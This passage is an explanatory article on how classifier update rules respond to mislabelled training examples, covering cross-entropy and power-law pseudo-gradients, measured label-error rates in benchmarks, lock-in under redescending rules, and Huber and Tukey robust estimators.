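# Mislabelled training examples and monotone update functions

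## Prediction errors, updates and wrong labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "chicken" or "dog" for a photograph. In supervised learning, the program starts with arbitrary numerical parameters and a large set of examples, each labelled by a person or an automatic process. Training goes through the examples and changes the parameters slightly after each one, by an amount that depends on how far the program's output was from the label. The update function is the rule that sets this amount. It is monotone if a larger error never produces a smaller update.

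A large error may mean that the label is wrong or that there is something the model has not yet learned. In *Tunable Sensitivity to Large Errors in Neural Network Training*, Keren, Sabato and Schuller (2016) called a monotone rule reasonable when nobody can identify the wrong labels. However, researchers in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot spoil, often recommend giving the very largest errors less weight.

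### One picture, two labels

*Softmax Regression*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has a small example that illustrates the steps. The input is a greyscale image of four pixels, and the classes are cat, chicken and dog. For each class, the classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It has fifteen parameters (twelve weights and three constants) and produces one raw score, or logit, per class. Suppose the logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3.

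The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit, giving 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and divides each result by their sum, 13.09. The resulting probabilities are 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog.

Suppose the label supplied with the picture is "chicken". The prediction error e is one minus the probability that the model gives to this label, so e = 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. Training minimises a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the same probability, here −log 0.69, or 0.37. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each logit increases with the others held fixed, and here it is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). Training steps against the gradient, so it raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities.

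Training changes the logits only by changing the parameters. The slope for a weight is the slope for its logit times the pixel value that the weight multiplies. With a pixel value of 0.5 and a step size (learning rate) of 0.1, the weight from that pixel to "chicken" rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.31, about 0.016.

If the same picture is labelled "dog", the prediction error is 0.90, the loss is about 2.3 and the gradient is (0.21, 0.69, −0.90). The weight from the same pixel to "dog" rises by 0.045, and the weight to "chicken" falls by about 0.034. If the picture shows a chicken, the wrong label has pushed the dog logit almost three times as hard as the right label would have pushed the chicken logit. The update would be exactly the same if the picture showed a dog that the model had misclassified as a chicken, and in that case it would be the right correction.

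### The update functions of three losses

That the gradient came out as prediction minus target is a general fact about cross-entropy, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Write p for the probability of the supplied label and z for its logit, and write pⱼ and zⱼ for any other class j. Softmax makes p equal to exp(z) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Differentiating that fraction gives two slopes:

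∂p/∂z = p(1 − p)

∂p/∂zⱼ = −p pⱼ

The slope of the cross-entropy loss, −log p, with respect to p is −1/p. Multiplying this by the slope of p with respect to each logit cancels p, leaving p − 1 for the supplied label's logit and pⱼ for every other logit. Each slope is therefore the predicted probability minus the target, which is one for the supplied label and zero elsewhere. Keren and colleagues, who go through the same derivation, call this signed difference the "prediction bias". The update function U(e) is the push that an example gives to the logit of its supplied label. Since p − 1 = −e, cross-entropy has U(e) = e.

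Other losses use the same softmax slopes but have a different slope in p. *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) works through several of them. Squared error on the labelled class's probability, (1 − p)², has a slope in p of −2(1 − p). Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives a push of 2p(1 − p)², which in terms of the error is U(e) = 2e²(1 − e). Absolute error, 1 − p, has a slope of −1, so U(e) = e(1 − e). (The textbook versions of both losses also add up the errors on the other classes. The paper drops those terms because raising p to one forces the other probabilities to zero.) All three losses push the logits in the same direction and differ only in the size of the push.

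| Error e | Cross-entropy: loss | Cross-entropy: update | Squared error: loss | Squared error: update | Absolute error: loss | Absolute error: update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Every loss in the table increases down its column, but not every update does. The squared-error update is largest at e = 2/3 and the absolute-error update at e = 1/2, and both are close to zero by e = 0.99. At that point, the cross-entropy update is about fifty times as large as the squared-error update and a hundred times as large as the absolute-error update.

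Softmax is nearly flat when a probability is close to zero. At p = 0.01, raising the logit by one unit lifts the probability only to about 0.027. Absolute error therefore falls by less than 0.02, so it gives training only a weak gradient on the logit. Cross-entropy falls by nearly one over the same step, because the logarithm is steep near zero and this offsets the flatness of softmax.

A loss can grow with the error while the update it produces shrinks, so an argument about the loss value may not hold for the update. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, found this mistake in earlier work, which had attributed the robustness of absolute error to its equal treatment of all examples. The slope of absolute error with respect to the probability p is the same for every example, but its slope with respect to the logits, which training passes back to the parameters,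 is largest for examples near p = 0.5.

Cross-entropy's update function is a rising straight line, so it is monotone. A rule that follows this line up to e = 0.5 and then stays level is also monotone, because a monotone function can stay level as long as it never falls. Squared and absolute error have redescending update functions, which rise with the error and then fall. Generalised cross-entropy is a family of losses that lie between cross-entropy and absolute error.

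An explicit assumption about bad labels can also produce a redescending update. *A robust logistic regression model*, a University of Edinburgh course note on two-class problems, assumes that each label has a small fixed chance of coming from a coin toss instead of from the model. The gradient is then the ordinary update multiplied by a factor that stays near one until the probability of the supplied label drops to about the corruption rate. With a corruption rate of 1%, the update rises until e is about 0.93, then falls to 0.66 at e = 0.99 and 0.17 at e = 0.999. With a higher corruption rate, the fall begins at a smaller e.

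### What the update function leaves out

The parameter change is the product of U(e) and the sensitivity of the logit to the parameter. For the small classifier above, that sensitivity is the input value, so an example with an error of 0.05 and an input value of 100 moves its weight more than five times as far as an example with an error of 0.9 and an input value of 1. In a deep network the sensitivity depends on every layer and has no such simple form, but it still multiplies the error.

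Capping U(e) therefore does not limit the damage. The Edinburgh note describes a corrupted example whose extreme input holds down a weight that many ordinary examples would have made large. Statisticians have a more precise version of this result for logistic regression, the two-class version of softmax with cross-entropy. According to *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016), a wrong label has bounded influence on the ordinary fit if the inputs are fixed, because a label can only be 0 or 1, but the influence of an extreme input is unbounded. Extreme inputs do little harm unless their labels contradict the model.

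A bad update does not always come with an unusual error. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) gives an example with two input features, of which only the first affects the label. At the correct parameters the weight on the second feature is zero, so neither the prediction nor the loss depends on that feature. The gradient for that weight is still the error times the second feature, so one extreme value of the feature can dominate the whole step. No choice of U(e) would catch this case, since the error may be quite ordinary.

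The two factors also combine in measuring how much a single example affects a fitted model. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) estimates this for logistic regression. A training example's effect on its own loss is roughly the squared prediction error times a rescaled form of leverage, which measures how far the input lies from the bulk of the data.

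### Kinds of wrong label

Label noise means wrong labels in the data, and theorists classify it by what the probability of a mistake depends on. In the simplest kind, symmetric noise, each label flips with the same fixed probability, and every wrong class is equally likely. For example, a clerk choosing product categories from a menu might click a random wrong entry one time in fifty.

Class-dependent noise has a different mistake rate for each pair of classes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the example of a tiger, which is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". A table can represent this noise, with a row for each true class and a column for each possible label.

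Even that table fails for input-dependent noise, because two examples of the same class can have different chances of a wrong label. The standard example, used in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), is a blurry X-ray, which doctors misread more often than a clear one. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites day-to-day error rates of 3–5% in radiology, with readers disagreeing in nearly a quarter of cases on some tasks. Input-dependent noise complicates the dispute over update functions. A blurry X-ray is more likely to have a wrong label and is also harder to classify when its label is right, so both explanations of a large error become more probable.

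### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues made the first broad count of wrong labels, using the test sets of ten well-known datasets. A trained model flagged examples whose labels looked doubtful, and the team had five crowd workers judge each flagged example it checked. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (quick sketches by internet users). The average is a minimum because nobody checked the examples that the model did not flag. Most of the confirmed mistakes were systematic confusions between classes, which is evidence against symmetric noise as a description of real data.

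For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, that count gave about 6% wrong labels in the validation set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch, with suggestions from models, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. They also found that 3.8% of the images show nothing from any of the thousand classes, so no label could have been right. A third of the images show objects from several classes. The error rate also depends on who does the relabelling. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an older one and found 11.1% of the labels wrong under the new one and 15.7% under the older one. The two agreed on whether the label was right for only 86% of images.

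All these figures are for test or validation data, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training set. Training labels can be much worse when the labelling is cheap. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, use labels that crowd workers produced for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under 1% of the labels in CIFAR-10's own test set are wrong. With three crowd workers per image, the majority vote was wrong for 9% of images, and at least one worker was wrong for 40%.

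Error rates in question sets for language models vary just as widely. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), a project to build Korean speech tests from English ones, used language models to check the answer keys of samples from several sets. It counted 13.4% of answers as wrong in Web Questions, 2.8% in TriviaQA and 0.2% in OpenBookQA. Most of the Web Questions errors were outdated answers or questions that allowed more than one answer, so "wrong" covers much besides clerical errors.

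Guo's paper also gives evidence on whether a large prediction error indicates a wrong label. All 66 classifiers failed to match the label on 1,892 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and 61% of those that the annotators could decide on had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. A single ResNet-50, a standard image network, failed to match the label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11% of all the images. The single-classifier result is more relevant to training, where there is usually only one model.

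## The requirement that a larger error never give a smaller update

In a paper presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2017, Keren, Sabato and Schuller studied how strongly a network should respond to hard examples, rather than how to deal with wrong labels. They started from the observation that beginners may skip examples that make no sense to them yet, while people improving a familiar skill may concentrate on exactly those. They wanted one adjustable number that would move training between these two habits. They guessed that hard examples should count for less in a shallow network, which can represent only fairly simple functions and will probably never fit them, and for more in a deep network, which has room to fit them.

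### Replacing the gradient

With cross-entropy, the push on the logit of the supplied label equals the prediction error, and nothing in the rule can be adjusted. Keren and colleagues explain why two simple changes to the loss do not solve this problem. Taking the logarithm of pᵏ instead of p only multiplies the loss by k, which is the same as changing the learning rate. Raising the logarithm itself to the power k changes the update, but a larger k does not consistently mean more or less sensitivity. At p = 0.5, for example, the push is 0.50 for k = 1, 0.69 for k = 2 and 0.31 for k = 8.

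They therefore changed the update directly. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for any parameter θ is a sum over the classes:

∂ℓ/∂θ = Σⱼ (∂zⱼ/∂θ) εⱼ

Here εⱼ is the prediction bias for class j. The new rule passes the biases through a function f before adding them up:

g(θ) = Σⱼ (∂zⱼ/∂θ) fⱼ(ε)

Keren and colleagues call g a pseudo-gradient. Any training method that uses gradients can use g in place of the gradient. If f leaves the biases unchanged, the result is ordinary cross-entropy training. The update function U(e) is the negative of f's component for the supplied label.

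### Three conditions on f

Keren and colleagues expect f to be monotone, "so that a larger prediction bias never results in a smaller update". They call this "a reasonable requirement if we cannot identify outliers", where an outlier is a training example with a wrong label. They give no further argument. Presumably, if mislabelled examples cannot be identified, a rule that reduces the largest updates would also reduce those from correctly labelled examples that the model has not learned yet.

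The condition has no such support once somebody can identify the wrong labels, and the paper does not discuss the cases in between. Usually nobody knows which labels are wrong, but a large error raises the odds of a wrong label, as Guo's ImageNet comparison showed. Keren's doctoral dissertation, *Neural Network Supervision* (2019), restates the monotone condition without the clause about outliers, which makes it look like a general principle.

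The sign condition requires the component of f for the supplied label to be negative and all the others to be positive. Training subtracts the pseudo-gradient, so the labelled logit rises and the other logits fall. The condition therefore rules out any method that pushes the model away from a supplied label that appears to be wrong.

The components of f must also add up to zero, a condition Keren and colleagues derive from a hypothetical case. Suppose a hidden unit has the same weight a to every output. Changing the unit's value then shifts all the logits equally. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, and there is no reason to change the weights leading into the unit. The pseudo-gradient for such a weight is a times the input value times the sum of the components of f. It is zero for every input only if that sum is zero. In preliminary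 experiments, rules that changed these weights anyway could make them explode or decay. Cross-entropy always meets the condition. In the example of the picture labelled "dog", the biases were 0.21, 0.69 and −0.90, which add up to zero.

### The power-law rule

Keren and colleagues made the update size a power of the error, U(e) = eᵏ, with k greater than zero. The supplied label gets −eᵏ, and the other classes share a total of +eᵏ, each in proportion to its own probability raised to the power k.

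| k | Push at e = 0.1 | Push at e = 0.5 | Push at e = 0.9 | Push at 0.9 divided by push at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 6,561 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 81 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| 0.0625 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

The last column matters most, because the learning rate can rescale all the pushes together. At k = 1 the rule is cross-entropy. When k is above 1, large errors dominate training. When k is near 0, every example pushes almost equally hard, whether the model gets it right or wrong. In that respect the rule resembles the "unhinged" loss, which has a constant slope and its own theory for randomly flipped labels (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015, *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*).

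The parameter k also affects how the downward push divides among the wrong classes. For the picture labelled "dog", cross-entropy pushes chicken down by 0.69 and cat by 0.21. At k = 2 it is 0.74 and 0.07, so nearly all of the push goes to the strongest wrong class, chicken. As k approaches 0, the split becomes equal.

Focal loss, from *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), is a better-known rule with a similar aim to setting k above 1. It multiplies cross-entropy by a power of the error to reduce the weight of easy examples, which are so numerous in object detection that they swamp the rest. Focal loss does not quite meet the monotone condition, because with its exponent set to 2, the push on the labelled logit peaks at about 1.13 near e = 0.94 and then falls to 1 as e approaches 1.

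### Is there a loss behind the rule?

Keren and colleagues proved that for any k other than 1 there is a network for which the pseudo-gradient is not the gradient of any loss. The proof uses a basic fact about derivatives. If a loss exists, the rate at which the slope for one weight changes with a second weight must equal the rate at which the slope for the second changes with the first. They compared two weights leaving the same hidden unit in a network with three outputs. One weight leads to the labelled class, with probability p₁, and the other to a wrong class, with probability p₂. The two rates agree only if

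p₂ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − p₁) = p₂ᵏ + p₃ᵏ

For k = 1 this always holds, because the probabilities sum to one. For k = 2 and probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.20. Keren and colleagues add that training with the pseudo-gradient might still minimise some quantity less directly.

The result needs at least three classes. With two, the only wrong class receives the whole downward push, so the equation always holds and a loss exists for every k. For k = 2, that loss is cross-entropy minus the prediction error. These two-class losses are convex because the push depends only on the margin and never gets smaller as the margin decreases.

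With more than two classes, the rule has no corresponding loss because of how it divides the update among the wrong classes. If the wrong classes shared the update in proportion to their probabilities, as they do under cross-entropy, a loss with slope −(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹/p would give exactly U(e) = eᵏ. A monotone update function can therefore come from an ordinary loss. This matters in practice because, as Keren acknowledges, people use the value of the loss to follow training, and a rule without a loss needs some other indicator, such as the size of the gradients.

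### A toy problem with a reversed strip

Keren and colleagues illustrate the rule with a problem small enough to solve by hand. Each input is a single number x, uniform between −1 and 1. The label is +1 if x lies between 0 and 0.95 and −1 otherwise, so the labels follow the sign of x except when x is above 0.95. The classifier has no hidden layer and can only split the line at one threshold t.

The best threshold is 0. It misclassifies only the strip, which is 0.05 of a line of length 2, or 2.5% of the inputs. Moving the threshold right to t also misclassifies the inputs between 0 and t, so the error is 2.5% plus t/2.

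Minimizing cross-entropy does not give this threshold. The gradient on the constant terms is zero only when the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of the labels. The label −1 has a share of 52.5%, but a threshold at 0 makes the predictions symmetric, with an average of 50% for each class. The threshold therefore moves right to about 0.05, and the error rises to about 5%.

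For each of seven values of k, Keren and colleagues trained the classifier ten times on 30,000 examples and averaged the results.

| k | Threshold | Test error | Test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.116 | 8.36% | 0.489 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 6.73% | 0.361 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 4.90% | 0.288 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 4.27% | 0.299 |
| 0.25 | 0.030 | 4.04% | 0.405 |
| 0.125 | 0.028 | 3.94% | 0.625 |
| 0.0625 | 0.022 | 3.61% | 1.190 |

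The error falls steadily as the rule gets flatter, but it stays above 2.5%, and no monotone rule can remove the gap. If the threshold were at 0, inputs between −0.95 and 0.95 would form mirrored pairs whose pushes on the constant terms cancel. The reversed strip and its mirror image at the left-hand end would both push towards −1, so the threshold would move. The strip's errors are close to 1, so under a monotone rule no example can push harder than those in the strip. Lowering k makes the other examples push harder relative to the strip, but it does not weaken the strip's push. As k approaches 0, the threshold of the best fit settles at about 0.026, which gives an error of 3.8%. The classifiers trained at k = 0.0625 ended slightly below that, presumably because training stopped before the threshold had settled. A rule that reduced the push for errors close to 1 could bring the threshold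 almost to 0 here, though such a rule can also go badly wrong.

The paper does not call the strip mislabelled, and the test data contain the same strip. The update function is the same whether or not the strip's labels are correct. If they are mistakes, the classifier's true error is only t/2, or about 2.5% for cross-entropy and 1.1% at k = 0.0625. If they are correct, the strip is a hard region that a network with a hidden layer could learn, unless its update rule ignored the strip.

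The position of the strip also matters, because the toy problem puts all the reversed labels on one side, at the inputs with the largest values. If the same number of wrong labels were scattered at random over the whole line, the problem would be symmetric and the threshold would stay at 0 for every k.

### Monotone and bounded

A flat rule helps in the toy problem by limiting how far the largest errors can outweigh the others. A monotone update is easy to confuse with a bounded one, which never exceeds a fixed ceiling. Three standard rules for predicting a number show the difference. The error u is the distance between the prediction and the recorded value, and the user chooses the cutoff ξ. Loh (2015), *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, gives the formulas for Huber's and Tukey's rules.

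| Rule | Push for an error of size u | Monotone | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | u | yes | no |
| Huber | u up to ξ, then ξ | yes | yes |
| Tukey's biweight | u(1 − u²/ξ²)² up to ξ, then 0 | no | yes |

Loh explains why capping the push matters. At the fitted parameters, the examples' pushes, each multiplied by its input, sum to zero. If the push is capped, one absurd value can change that sum only by a limited amount. Tukey's rule ignores the value entirely once its error passes ξ. This makes the loss non-convex, so training can end at a poor solution.

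A ceiling on the update does not guarantee the right answer when many wrong values lie on the same side. In *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, Klooster and Nielsen (2025) studied the simplest case, estimating the centre of a set of measurements when a fixed share of them is bad. The median and Huber's estimator, both monotone and bounded, stay within limits as long as more than half of the data are good. With one-sided contamination, though, neither converges on the true centre, however much data there is. If a tenth of the values are bad and all lie far to the right of the rest, the median of the whole set is the 55.6th percentile of the good values, which is about 0.14 standard deviations too high for a normal distribution. The flat rules in the toy problem fail in the same way.

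Tukey's estimator converges on the true centre only under conditions that Klooster and Nielsen give. The bad values must lie far from the good ones, and the share of good values must be larger than the median requires. The user must also supply an estimate of the spread of the good values to set the cutoff, and bad data distort the usual estimates of spread.

In classification the prediction error cannot exceed one, so cross-entropy and every version of the power-law rule have a push of at most one. This bound cannot settle the dispute over wrong labels, which is about whether the push should start to fall before the error reaches its maximum. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on derivative manipulation, make the opposite demand to that of Keren and colleagues: "a noisy example should have a smaller derivative magnitude". A bound alone does not meet that demand, because a mislabelled example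 can still have as large a push as any other.

Gradient clipping caps the size of the gradient during training. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) describes an earlier finding that clipping the gradient with respect to the parameters does little against wrong labels, and a remedy that instead clips the slope of the loss with respect to p, the probability the model gives the label. For cross-entropy, that slope is 1/p in size, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. If the cap is 10, then at p = 0.01 the slope drops from 100 to 10, and after multiplication by the softmax factor p(1 − p), the push on the logit drops from 0.99 to about 0.10. Capping the slope therefore makes the update to the logit redescending, meaning that it shrinks toward zero when the error is large.

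### The experiments on image datasets

Keren and colleagues tested the power-law rule on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), using networks with one, three or five hidden layers. For each combination of dataset, network size and momentum (a training setting that carries part of each step over to the next), they chose k by cross-validation, training on part of the training data and measuring the error on the rest. They tuned the learning rate separately for each k, then compared the chosen rule with cross-entropy at its own best learning rate on the test set.

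The table below counts the outcomes over all the settings in the paper and its supplement, which Keren collects in the dissertation. Where cross-validation chose k = 1, the rule was identical to cross-entropy, so there was nothing to compare.

| Hidden layers | Settings | Chose k below 1 | Chose k = 1 | Chose k above 1 | Lower test error than cross-entropy | Largest gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
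| 1 | 33 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 31 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 1.6 |

The pattern fits the guess about depth, and the 31 wins in 33 settings for shallow networks are unlikely to be luck. But most of the gains are small. On MNIST, a typical improvement cut the error from 1.76% to 1.74%, or two images out of 10,000. The larger gains came on SVHN and the CIFAR datasets, for networks that still misclassified about 16% of the test images on SVHN, 45% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. Three of the five-layer networks did slightly worse than cross-entropy. The comparison across depths is also not quite even, because Keren and colleagues dropped the two smallest values of k for the deeper networks after poor preliminary results.

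Setting k to 0.125 reduced a shallow CIFAR-100 network's test error from 73.69% to 73.11% but raised its test cross-entropy from 3.2 to 13.6. The likely reason is that examples the model already gets right still produce large updates. At this k, an example with an error of 0.01 produces an update at 56% of full strength, so the logits keep growing and the model becomes far too confident, even when it is wrong. A k this small is therefore a poor choice for anyone who needs the probabilities as well as the predicted class.

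Keren calls the work exploratory and notes that it covers only fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Keren left convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, for future work. The paper by Keren and colleagues has four citations in Scopus, according to a university record, so few researchers seem to have taken up the method.

The experiments are weak evidence about wrong labels. Keren and colleagues describe low sensitivity as a form of implicit noise reduction, but they did not corrupt any labels. Northcutt and colleagues later found hardly any wrong test labels in MNIST, 0.54% in CIFAR-10 and 5.85% in CIFAR-100. If the training labels are similar, MNIST and CIFAR-10 had almost no wrong labels. CIFAR-100 had more, but the selected k was above 1 for three of its four five-layer networks, which gives wrong labels more influence.

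These experiments assumed the monotone requirement. Every positive k gives an update that rises with the error, so Keren and colleagues compared steep monotone rules with flat ones but never compared either with a redescending rule.

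## What can happen when large errors are discounted

An update rule that discounts large errors can keep a model's belief wrong even when most of the labels contradict it. This is the main argument for a monotone rule. The derivation below includes every step because it is not in the paper by Keren and colleagues.

### The average push on one repeated input

Suppose the same picture of a chicken appears many times in the training data, and the only classes are chicken and dog. A fraction η of the copies are mislabelled "dog". The model assigns probability p to "chicken" and 1 − p to "dog".

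A copy with the right label has an error of 1 − p and pushes the chicken logit up by U(1 − p). A copy with the wrong label has an error of p. It pushes the dog logit up by U(p) and the chicken logit down by the same amount, because the pushes on the logits add up to zero. The average push on the chicken logit is therefore

G(p) = (1 − η) U(1 − p) − η U(p)

Training raises p where G is positive and lowers it where G is negative, so p settles where G changes from positive to negative as p increases.

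Suppose U is monotone. As p rises, the error on the right labels shrinks, so the first term of G cannot grow, and the error on the wrong labels grows, so the second term, which is subtracted, cannot shrink. G therefore never rises with p, and it can cross zero only once or stay at zero over one interval. If an error of zero produces no update and an error of one produces an update, G is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1, so it must cross zero. Training ends there whatever the initial value of p.

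The crossing is also above p = 0.5. At p = 0.5 both errors are 0.5, so G = (1 − 2η) U(0.5), which is positive if fewer than half of the labels are wrong and an error of 0.5 gives any push. Since G never rises with p, it is also positive at every p below 0.5. A monotone rule therefore always ends up giving the majority label the higher probability.

With η = 0.2, cross-entropy gives G = 0.8 − p and rests at p = 0.8, the share of right labels. For the power-law rule U(e) = eᵏ, setting G to zero gives

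p / (1 − p) = 4^(1/k)

Suppose that in a two-class problem 80% of the labels for an input are correct, and each update is proportional to the error raised to the power k. Training settles where the updates from correct and incorrect labels balance, at a probability p for the correct class. At k = 0.5 the odds in favour of the correct class are 16 to 1, so p is 0.94. At k = 2 they are 2 to 1, so p is 0.67. A rule that follows cross-entropy (k = 1) up to an error of 0.5 and then stays constant settles at 0.875.

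### Lock-in

Suppose we train with cross-entropy but drop every example whose error is above 0.9, to guard against wrong labels. If the model starts at p = 0.05, it is nearly certain that the chicken is a dog. The right labels then have an error of 0.95, so the rule drops them all, and the wrong labels have an error of 0.05, so the rule keeps them. The average push is 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.01, and the model becomes more certain that the picture shows a dog, although 80% of the labels are "chicken". This is called lock-in, and it happens because the labels that would correct the model have errors so large that the rule discards them.

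The rule settles at one of three values of p, depending on where p starts: 0 from below 0.1, 0.8 from between 0.1 and 0.9, and 1 from above 0.9. In the last case the rule works as intended. It drops the wrong labels, and the model becomes certain of the right class, which does not happen with cross-entropy.

The table gives the average push for η = 0.2 under five rules. Positive numbers move the model towards the right class.

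| p | Cross-entropy | Power law, k = 0.5 | Squared error | Absolute error | Cross-entropy, errors above 0.9 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.016 | 0.006 | −0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.071 | 0.029 | −0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.014 | 0.029 | 0.04 |

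### A monotone rule is sufficient but not necessary

Squared and absolute error both redescend, but neither gives a negative push in the upper rows of the table. For absolute error, U(e) = e(1 − e) has the same value at e and at 1 − e, so the average push is (1 − 2η) p(1 − p). This is positive at every p between 0 and 1 as long as most labels are right, so absolute error always pushes the prediction towards the majority label, all the way to p = 1.

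The general condition follows from the formula for G. At an error e above 0.5 on the right labels, the wrong labels have an error of 1 − e. The model moves the wrong way if

U(e) < [η / (1 − η)] U(1 − e)

With 20% wrong labels, the fraction in brackets is one quarter. Lock-in then requires some large error to produce an update less than a quarter the size of the one its mirror image produces, for example an error of 0.95 compared with one of 0.05. A rule avoids lock-in for every η below one half if U(e) is at least as large as U(1 − e) whenever e is above 0.5. Every monotone rule meets this condition. So does squared error, which settles at 0.8 in the example, as cross-entropy does.

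The rule in the Edinburgh course note, which allows for labels that come from a coin toss, also meets the condition. If the assumed chance that a label comes from a coin toss is 40%, which makes 20% of labels wrong because half the tosses come out right, the model settles at p = 1. If the assumed chance is 1%, it settles at 0.803, little better than with cross-entropy.

An update in the right direction can still be too small to matter. At p = 0.01, the update from absolute error is about 1/130 the size of the update from cross-entropy. If training changes the two logits directly with a learning rate of 0.1, raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 40 average updates with cross-entropy and about 900 with absolute error. In a network, other examples change the same parameters in the meantime and can easily outweigh such small updates.

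A new network with many classes starts by giving each one a low probability. With a hundred classes, that probability is about 0.01, so every label, right or wrong, starts with an error of about 0.99. A rule that drops examples with errors above 0.9 would drop the entire dataset at the first step. Designers of redescending losses for deep networks have had to deal with this problem.

### When most labels for an input are wrong

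Suppose now that 80% of the chicken's labels say "dog". Exchanging the names of the two classes turns this into the earlier problem. In symbols, writing η as a subscript,

G₁₋η(1 − p) = −Gη(p)

An update function depends only on the size of an error, so it treats a wrong majority of labels the same as a right one. From an undecided start at p = 0.5, every rule with a nonzero update there moves towards the more common label. When that label is wrong, a monotone rule ends on the wrong side from any start. Absolute error ends at complete certainty in the wrong class, whereas cross-entropy stops at p = 0.2.

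With lock-in, a model can keep a correct belief even when most of the labels are wrong. If the rule drops errors above 0.9 and p starts at 0.95, the wrong labels have no effect and p rises to 1. This depends entirely on the starting belief, and the same rule preserves a wrong belief just as well when most of the labels are right. Lock-in helps only if the model has already learned something reliable from other inputs.

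With more than two classes, the right label can get the highest probability without being in the majority. If 40% of the labels are right and the others are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, training with cross-entropy settles at a probability of 0.40 for the right class and 0.07 for each of the others. The danger comes from mistakes that concentrate on one wrong class, and most of the confirmed errors that Northcutt and colleagues found were systematic confusions of this kind.

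### Ten observations and three estimators

Statisticians have argued about the same choice since the 1960s, usually in the context of finding the centre of a set of measurements. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports on industrial, medical and seismological data and concluded that such data usually contained 5–10% wrong values.

In 1964 Peter Huber proposed the rule that caps how hard each example can push the estimate. Frank Hampel and John Tukey later preferred redescending rules, in which the push shrinks again when the error is large. In each case the estimate is the point where the pushes sum to zero.

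If six of ten observations are at 0 and the other four are mistakes at 10, the mean is 4. Huber's estimate with a threshold of 1 is the value t at which six pulls of size t from the correct observations balance four pulls of size 1 from the mistakes, so t = 4/6, or about 0.67. The result doesn't depend on the starting point. If the mistakes were at 1,000, Huber's estimate would be the same, but the mean would be 400.

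Tukey's rule with a cut-off of 5 gives an estimate of 0 from any start below 5 and 10 from any start above 5. If the estimate starts at 0, the four observations at 10 are beyond the cut-off and have no effect, so it stays exactly at 0. If it starts at 10, the six good observations have no effect for the same reason, and it stays at 10.

Of the two answers, 0 has the lower total under Tukey's loss, which levels off at about 4.2 for each ignored observation. The rule ignores four observations at 0, for a total of 16.7, and six at 10, for a total of 25. A search over all values would choose 0, but a method that moves downhill in small steps cannot get there from 10, because the total first rises to about 42 at the midpoint.

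Huber's rule has no such barrier, but it does not always give a single answer. With five observations at 0 and five at 10, the pushes cancel at every value between 1 and 9. The average-push formula also allows this flat interval.

### Influence

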